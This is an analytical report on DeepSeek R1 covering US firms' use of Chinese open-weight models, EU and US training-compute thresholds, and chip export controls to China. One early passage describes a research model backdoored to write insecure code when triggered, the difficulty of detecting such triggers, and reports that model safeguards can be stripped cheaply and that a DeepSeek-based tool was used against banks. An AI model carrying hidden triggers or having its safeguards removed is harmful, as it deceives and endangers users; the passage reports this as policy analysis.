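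The models are in everyday use, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's version of Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Because that estimate was for a single model built into a larger system, it gives some support to Heim's view that switching is easy but also shows the limits of that view.

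The comparison with Huawei is weak in one important respect. A supplier may keep access to network equipment through maintenance and updates, but Alibaba can't switch off the copies that Airbnb runs on American servers. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The developer's loss of control is worrying when the user is a criminal, but it also protects legitimate users from the developer.

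Free access to future models is less certain. The chairmen point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. A company that had built its products around free Chinese updates might then have to pay for newer models or fall behind its competitors.

Another worry is that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in the weights. Heim described an American experiment in which researchers trained a model to write normal code until it met a trigger, after which it wrote code with security holes. Such a trigger is very hard to find among billions of numbers unless the tester knows what to look for. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger is possible, but it didn't involve DeepSeek. CAISI's result on hijacking is better evidence against using R1 in sensitive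 systems, and it applies even if DeepSeek had no bad intentions.

The chairmen also worry about attackers. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars. They cite public reports that a hacker broke into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. By then DeepSeek had released several models stronger than R1, so the attack is better evidence of how open models had developed than of the danger of the original release.

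Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. They call for the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require records of which models a product contains, and support an American open-weight programme. The committees questioned DoorDash in the summer. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the point about cost is fair, since the committees found that price was one of the main reasons companies chose these models.

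A ban on federal use would protect government systems from hijacked agents and hidden triggers, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. An American alternative good enough to replace the Chinese models would make companies less dependent on China, but attackers could download it too and strip its safeguards just as cheaply.

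## Whether R1 undermined training-compute thresholds

The European Union, the Biden administration and California all used training compute to identify the most dangerous AI models, because for years the most capable language models had also taken the most compute to train. R1 came close to o1's performance with about a third of the compute at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Some researchers concluded that training compute no longer shows which models deserve attention. R1 supports part of that conclusion, mainly because V3 was trained efficiently and much less because of the long chains of thought that made R1 famous.

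### What the thresholds do

The EU's AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware.

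The compute threshold is a default that officials can override in both directions. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the weights, and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the reason. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10²⁶, and Ord notes that it adds a test based on the company's revenue. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill,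 SB 1047, which combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of over $100 million.

### The dispute before R1

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using training compute as a first filter. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. These relationships are all imprecise, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

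A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can verify it without seeing the model. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold, while using the same algorithms, gets a worse model. Training compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which models get a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. They expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk.

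Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between training compute and capability was already changing too fast for any fixed threshold. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Better data, fine-tuning and more inference compute can improve a model while adding little or no training compute. Hooker also objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over another number, and that the rules left unclear which operations to count.

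Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the limited role they proposed for thresholds, which was to select models for further testing. Later tests can clear harmless models that exceed the threshold, so this answers the complaint that compute measures risk badly. It doesn't answer the point about small models, because models below the threshold don't have to be tested.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, argued that this weakness was worth accepting. Testing every new model would catch some dangerous ones that a compute threshold misses, but it would require thousands of tests on models that obviously aren't dangerous, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. The dispute therefore depends on how many capable models fall below the threshold, and how capable they are.

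### How much compute R1 took

By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, V3's pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's reasoning stage, including R1-Zero, used 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. If the chips did useful arithmetic at the same rate in both, the reasoning stage added about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total is 35% of the EU threshold and less than 4% of the American ones.

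The chip-time estimate for the reasoning stage is probably too high, because chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in pre-training. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, generating and training on them took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, while the chip-time estimate for the same run is nearly eight times as high. Hooker had complained about this kind of ambiguity, though it makes little difference to R1's total compute.

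Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count compute used in the reasoning stage. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, in the largest language-model case they knew of, about 14%. R1 fits within that range. But in October 2025 Ord cited a report that xAI had spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. By that estimate, counting only pre-training would have missed about half of Grok 4's total, so the EU's broader definition has held up better.

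### Efficient training and added inference

A capable model can stay below a training-compute threshold because its developer trained it efficiently or because users spend more compute on each answer. Governments could respond to efficient training by periodically lowering the threshold. Added inference is harder to address, because the same weights are more or less capable depending on the user's budget, which a regulator can't learn from the training run.

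V3 is a clear case of efficient training. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1, which by the same rule took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. So a month before R1 came out, an ordinary chat model of that class had already been trained with less compute than the threshold.

Some erosion of the threshold was predictable. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, it falls threefold in a little over 13 months. A model trained with V3's compute in December 2024 should therefore have matched a 10²⁵ FLOP model from November 2023, about seven months before the EU adopted the Act. This is the gradual erosion that Heim and Koessler expected. The elevenfold difference in training compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 was much more abrupt, but it came mostly from V3's mixture-of-experts design, and each developer can switch to that design only once.

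Training compute can misrank the capabilities of models trained in different ways. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B, which was trained on R1's outputs, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP including Meta's pre-training. That is nearly twice as much as R1, but the distilled model is weaker. A regulator who inspected models in order of training compute, highest first, would inspect it before R1.

DeepSeek added about 5% to V3's training compute to make R1, which also used more inference because it wrote much longer answers. Extra inference alone would not have produced R1's gains, since GPT-4o barely improved with repeated attempts at contest problems. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that scaling inference did not work very well on earlier models, and that reinforcement learning made later ones better able to use it.

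### Ord's rule of thumb

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* offers a formula for comparing inference with pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

In Ord's example, each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference performs like one trained with about 10²⁷. Ord warned in February 2025 that inference scaling could break the whole approach of governing AI through training-compute thresholds. The October version says only that it may "complicate" the approach.

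V3's pre-training compute falls short of 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 3.04, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. If a tenfold increase in inference compute makes up for 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, R1 would need about 5 times its normal inference compute to perform like a 10²⁵ model, and about 130 times to perform like a 10²⁶ model. The 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1 in earlier research, and across that range the multiple for a 10²⁶ model runs from about 920 down to about 30.

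| Value used in place of 0.7 | What ten times the inference is worth in pre-training | Extra inference to reach 10²⁵ | Extra inference to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 3 times | 30 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 5 times | 130 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 9 times | 930 times |

Ord's rule also needs a definition of normal inference. If GPT-4o's answers are the normal length, R1 by default uses about 12 times the normal amount of inference on an average contest problem. Under the rule, it would then perform like a model trained with 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the EU threshold.

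By the same calculation, about 11 answers from R1, costing about 20 cents in total, would be enough to match a 10²⁶ model. That seems far too few, given how little R1 gained from extra attempts at the AIME. Nobody could compare R1 with a real 10²⁶ model, either. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found about 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and none known above 10²⁶.

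Ord acknowledged that a formula with no upper limit can't be right for large multiples of inference compute. Many methods of using inference reach a plateau, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. But Ord expected later methods to plateau at higher levels of compute. OpenAI had already shown that o3's score was still rising when it used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

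Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the rule on newer data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. The article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would almost exactly match Ord's 0.7. But 1.6 million is 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 0.86. On these figures, R1 would need 3.6 times as much inference to match a 10²⁵ model and about 50 times as much to match a 10²⁶ model.

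Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Gains from extra inference compute levelled off for models from every period studied, though they tended to level off later for newer models. The gains also varied between tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using software tools.

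The project was part of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a finding that thresholds still work supports its host's position. V3's training run used more than three times that limit. A threshold can therefore be set low enough to cover models like R1, but it would then also cover far more developers.

### Does R1 show threshold decoupling?

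In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi presents R1 as an example of "threshold decoupling". The abstract uses this term for combining a training run below the compute threshold with extra inference to reach frontier-level abilities without enhanced scrutiny. The poster puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and notes that R1 matched o1's reported performance.

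R1 was below the threshold, and it was close to the best public model on mathematics and competitive programming. The comparison with o1 can't show that inference made up for a lack of training, because o1 also writes long chains of thought. If R1 needed less training than o1, the main reason must be how DeepSeek trained it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute, so outsiders don't know how large the difference was.

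A comparison with chat models gives more support to Caparelli Piochi's argument. R1 scored far higher than GPT-4o on the AIME, and it could not have done so without writing at length. But the gain required reasoning training as well as inference. R1 therefore shows that an extra stage of training that takes little compute can make inference much more valuable. It is weak evidence that users can bring any model below the threshold to the frontier by using more inference compute.

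Later models are better examples of gains from extra inference. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that, by combining its own answers in a new way, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. All four models can reason at length, so extra inference probably explains more of these results than it does of R1's match with o1.

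In a poster, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget users can set, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and log the reasoning in high-risk uses. Testing at the full budget is sensible, since a model that seems harmless when it reasons briefly may show dangerous abilities when it reasons for longer. But it wouldn't have brought R1 under the EU's systemic-risk rules, which depend on training compute or designation. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi suggests that developers disclose the budget in the model's documentation, but this wouldn't limit people who download the model, because they set their own budgets.

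The poster also warns that when models act as agents, inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train them. For R1, this can only be true of inference compute summed across all users. A single task that called the model 500 times and generated 32,768 tokens each time would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to pre-train V3.

### What is left of the filter

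Within days of the sell-off, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that R1 had not made compute thresholds pointless. He reasoned that DeepSeek had found ways to economize, but that the same methods would have given better results with more compute, and that larger companies could now adopt them too. This is the performance effect again, and open models' slower catch-up with o3 confirmed it.

The reply works if thresholds are meant to find the most capable models in the world. Those models probably still come from the largest training runs, so a regulator can still use compute to decide where to look for new abilities early. Transformer defended thresholds on this ground, as a way to catch risks that no existing model poses but the next generation might.

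A training-compute threshold works much less well for finding every model with a particular dangerous ability. Once a large model has the ability, more efficient training will eventually produce it in models below any fixed threshold. Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets applies here too, since the threshold has to keep falling to catch a fixed ability but keep rising to track the frontier. Heim and Koessler gave reasons for moving it in either direction and didn't settle which should take priority.

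R1 thus confirmed Hooker's warning that capable models would appear below the threshold. It did much less to undermine Heim and Koessler's narrower claim. Missing R1 also did little harm if Ball was right that it was not capable enough for truly dangerous uses. Missing a model like GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattack tools, would be much more serious.

### R1 under the EU's rules

R1's training compute, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is far above the Act's threshold for a general-purpose model but below its threshold for presumed systemic risk. R1's weights are public and its licence is permissive, so it appears to qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions. DeepSeek would then not have to appoint an EU representative or write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on R1. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Because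 R1 came out before 2 August 2025, when these duties began, DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission could designate R1 as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. DeepSeek would then lose the exemptions and take on the heavier duties. But designation depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models at the time. The case for designating R1 was strongest in early 2025, before the rules applied, and was much weaker by late 2026.

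The rules for modified models leave a larger gap. According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the change takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For R1 that is nearly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than almost any company customizing it would use. If a European start-up, rather than DeepSeek, had downloaded V3 and given it R1's reasoning training, the change would have taken about 5% of V3's training compute. The start-up would have turned an ordinary chat model into a rival to o1, but would normally have had no duties as a provider.

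Distilled models fall below the limit by an even wider margin. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, well under the Act's 10²³ level for general-purpose models even without the one-third rule. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for up to a tenfold saving in compute when a developer reuses another model. If regulators applied the full factor to the distilled Llama 70B, its total would rise from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and pass the EU threshold, while R1 itself would stay below it. This odd result shows how hard it is to fix the count with a single correction.

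### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU kept its approach and began to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU had amended the Act in May 2026 to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). Caparelli Piochi's poster still gave 10²⁵ FLOP as the EU threshold in 2026. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and its guidelines describe compute as an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach for now.

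Proposals for additional triggers include counting inference compute and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models with reasoning training. That lower threshold would have covered R1. Another proposal is to replace the fixed threshold with one that is updated each year based on the models released.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress, which makes training more efficient, the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. It also lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways around those rules.

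Regulators also face the opposite problem, as more models exceed the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. If the EU lowered its threshold far enough to include R1, the Commission would have to supervise more than 165 models. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ to keep the number manageable, a developer as efficient as DeepSeek could use almost 29 times R1's compute before the presumption applied.

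## What R1 showed about chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek released R1. Some commentators concluded from R1 that the restrictions had failed, or had even helped Chinese engineers. Others replied that DeepSeek had trained the model on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and that the restrictions would hurt Chinese companies later, when they tried to run more experiments and serve more users. Part of that reply can now be checked against nearly two years of evidence, but by late 2026 the Chinese government was also turning away American chips, which makes the effect of the American rules harder to isolate.

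### The gap in the first rule

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on how much arithmetic a chip can do and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that officials mistakenly expected the rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that exceeded only one of the limits.

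Nvidia had a quicker way, using the tiny fuses in its chips that let it switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their links to other chips without slowing their arithmetic, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, needed only minor redesign. Officials knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working but took until October 2023 to ban both chips. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though this includes some chips that few people use for AI.

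Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power but fast memory. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China | Main handicap |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | None |
| H100 | Never | None |
| A800 and H800 | Until October 2023 | Slower links between chips |
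| H20 | Until April 2025, then under licence from that summer | About 15% of the H100's arithmetic |
| H200 | Under licence from January 2026 | None |

Lin and Heim argue that an earlier fix to the export controls would have forced DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. H20s do arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly, so the same number would have needed about 380 days, and finishing on time would have required some 13,700. The real penalty would have been smaller, because V3's chips spent much of their time exchanging data and the H20's links are faster than the H800's. A better rule in 2022 would probably have delayed V3 and made it more expensive, but might not have prevented it.

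### What DeepSeek ran on

DeepSeek reported using H800s for both V3 and R1. Some Chinese media claimed that it had trained R1 on H100s, which it would have had good reason to hide. CSIS cites a counterargument from the analyst Ben Thompson, at least for V3. Many of DeepSeek's techniques are ways of coping with slow links between chips, and it would have needed them much less on H100s. This is good evidence about the V3 run but weak evidence of what other chips the company owned.

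DeepSeek's parent fund had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any export restrictions. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that the fund and DeepSeek had since added 50,000 newer chips: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Heim and Huang repeated a different report, of 50,000 H800s. Outsiders therefore don't know the total or the mix of chips with any confidence.

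If SemiAnalysis was right, Nvidia made four-fifths of the newer chips for China and could legally sell them there at the time, while the H100s must have come through smugglers or some other illegal route. Smuggling on that scale was possible. In 2024 journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed sales to China, although the interviews didn't connect the networks to DeepSeek.

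The dispute matters more for the experiments that led to R1's final training runs than for the runs themselves, which needed only 512 chips. Heim and Huang point out that DeepSeek could also rent chips from Chinese and foreign cloud companies without breaking the rules.

### Did scarcity help?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared two days after the stock-market sell-off. It argues that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers had to find more efficient methods while American engineers could solve problems by adding chips. It also names two older weaknesses in the controls, a black market in chips and the ease of using chips in another country over the internet. It recommends that the United States try to stay ahead by investing at home instead of trying to slow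 China down.

The H800's slow links clearly did steer DeepSeek towards particular techniques. For the controls to backfire, however, the gain in efficiency would have to outweigh the loss of chips. Suppose the controls left a company with 1/k of the chips it would otherwise have had, and the pressure made its methods s times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Its effective compute would change by a factor of

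s / k.

If the company lost three-quarters of its chips (k = 4), scarcity would have to make its methods more than four times as efficient to leave it better off. V3's training cost was on the industry's trend or modestly ahead of it, which leaves little room for an extra gain that large. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far more chips. Both sides then gain the factor s, and the Chinese company is still behind by a factor of k.

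CSIS and RAND add that American companies were also pursuing efficiency, and that DeepSeek's parent fund had been obsessed with fast computing long before the controls. Lin and Heim write that start-ups would lead the field if having little compute produced better AI. CSIS also notes that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so most of those it didn't sell in China went to American buyers.

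DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also described a two- to fourfold disadvantage in computing power. CSIS treats this as the penalty for using H800s, but in the version that Heim and Huang quote, half of the fourfold gap comes from less efficient use of data, which chip rules don't explain. Liang's complaint is strong evidence that the controls burdened DeepSeek, but his figure is a poor measure of how much.

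### Why R1 was an early test

According to Heim and Huang, effective controls began only in October 2023, 15 months before R1. Chinese companies were still using data centres with tens of thousands of chips that they had bought earlier, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. The gap would show when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their older centres.

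Export controls work slowly. In a hypothetical case, two companies start with 50,000 chips each. One can't buy any more, and the other doubles its stock every year. After 15 months, the second company has 2.4 times as many chips as the first, a gap that a clever design can make up for. After four years, it has 16 times as many.

Amodei similarly argued in his essay that the controls could still keep China from getting the millions of chips that he expected later models to need. These views are not fully independent, since Heim co-wrote two of the pieces and had made much the same case on ChinaTalk before R1. Allen supports the controls but expects them at best to slow China down. He thinks even that requires stopping large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, from offering a good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

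R1 shows that the chips one well-equipped Chinese company had by 2024 were enough to build one excellent model. Anyone who expected the first two years of controls to prevent that was wrong. R1 can't show which experiments DeepSeek dropped for lack of chips, what other Chinese companies never attempted, or how good R1 would have been with ten times the compute. A policy that limits a whole industry's chip supply could fail to stop the best company and still reduce what the industry achieves.

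"Too early to tell" can also become an excuse for dismissing any evidence. Heim avoided this by predicting in December 2024 that the chip shortage would first limit how many users a company could serve.

### Why reasoning models made the H20 matter

When a model writes text, the chip has to read the active weights from memory for each new token. For one conversation, the speed per chip can't exceed

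memory speed / size of the weights read per token.

Generating each token with R1 requires reading about 37 GB of weights from memory at eight bits per parameter. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 GB a second, enough for up to 108 tokens a second, while the H100's delivers 3,350 GB, enough for 91. The H20 can therefore be slightly faster at this task, despite having 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H100 is faster when a server handles many requests at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Long chains of thought make memory speed matter more again, because the chip must also reread the stored data for each conversation.

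The October 2023 rule had focused on how fast chips do arithmetic, which matters most in pre-training. Reasoning models use much more of their compute to generate text, both for users and during reinforcement learning. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies were already using 60% to 80% of their compute for deployment before reasoning models arrived.

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in such chips, to China. But Nvidia could still sell H20s containing the same kind of memory. RAND called for the United States to stop allowing these sales, and complained that news of the memory ban had leaked five months in advance, giving Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

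### Sales to China from April 2025 to late 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, as Lin and Heim had wanted, but it let sales resume that summer. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 officials began reviewing applications case by case. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, so the government was now licensing a better chip than the H800 it had banned in 2023.

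Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change. He argued that American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. The main objection was that the H200 would strengthen Chinese companies in both training and inference. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

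Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its reliance on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission. That is 12 times SemiAnalysis' estimate of DeepSeek's stock of newer chips. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Huang's argument now looks weaker, because a government determined to become independent of American chips can refuse them even when its companies want them.

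Two days later the United States tightened a different part of the export controls with a rule on foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, one of the weaknesses that Brookings had named 22 months earlier. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the export rules through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, unless the buyer is American-owned.

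Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's is about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 run, with 2,048 chips of the same arithmetic speed, would have reached nearly three times the threshold, while the 512-chip run that produced R1-Zero would have stayed below it. The rule can therefore cover a Chinese company that rents enough chips to build a base model quickly, but not necessarily one that adds reasoning training to a base model it already has.

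### Did the shortage appear in deployment?

When DeepSeek's app became popular in early 2025, the service had widespread outages and the company stopped accepting new users for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. CSIS considers a lack of chips far more likely, and thinks DeepSeek reopened sign-ups after buying or renting more. But OpenAI, which faced no export controls, also had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it was short of chips. A few weeks of trouble after a sudden rush of users are consistent with Heim's prediction, but they are only weak evidence for it.

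Later signs are more convincing because the shortage lasted. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek decided to double the price of its interface at peak hours. Companies with plenty of chips might also charge more at peak hours, as electricity suppliers do. But Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

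The chip shortage did not keep R1 from spreading. Companies with more chips could host it themselves, and CSIS reports that the price of renting H100s rose as customers set up DeepSeek's models. Export controls can deprive DeepSeek of customers and revenue, but they have little effect on someone outside China who wants to use an open model. Heim and Huang make a related point that a shortage could hold back mass surveillance, which needs inference on an enormous scale, while a single user needs very few chips.

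Training also seems to have suffered. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a flagship model with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training. By the usual rule, that took

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about three times as much as V3 had taken less than a year and a half earlier. CSIS quotes an estimate from Epoch AI that the computing resources behind AI were growing 4.6-fold a year, which over the same time would mean roughly an eightfold increase. DeepSeek may have preferred a cheaper model, and by September 2026 it was also trying to raise billions of dollars, so money may have become a limit as well. Still, slow growth in training compute is what supporters of the controls expected.

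DeepSeek also kept making its models more efficient. When handling a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 did and a tenth of the memory for the conversation. The company estimated that its reasoning performance was three to six months behind the best closed models. By that estimate, the chip shortage had not put DeepSeek far behind.

### Huawei's chips

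Heim was right that deployment would come under pressure, but deployment is also where Chinese chips can most easily replace Nvidia's. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its successor to R1 after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference.

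James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes a team that has since used about 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train V4. This is real progress, though post-training usually takes much less compute than pre-training.

DeepSeek's largest known plan is for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the company wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips to run its models for users. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the same report, adds that the order could take more than a year to fill, because shortages of parts such as high-end memory limit Huawei to hundreds of thousands of these chips in 2026. The memory restrictions of December 2024 may have contributed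 to these shortages, which would make them more effective than the better-known ban on the H800.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models for customers on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes the company as saying that Ascend had been proven in real service. Other Chinese companies can now reuse the software. This makes a stronger case that the controls backfired than the argument that scarcity led to clever algorithms. By keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, the United States gave Huawei eager customers and DeepSeek a reason to help improve Huawei's software. However, Beijing's own import limits had the same effect, and China already wanted its own chips.

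The next test of export controls is whether DeepSeek can train its flagship model on Huawei's chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors to expect the first training chips from Huawei as early as the last quarter of 2026. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to make those chips the main hardware for DeepSeek's next flagship. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the news of this plan to unnamed industry sources, and DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei chips is another reason for caution. If V5 succeeds, DeepSeek will no longer need Nvidia to train a leading open model, though it will still depend on how many chips Huawei can make.
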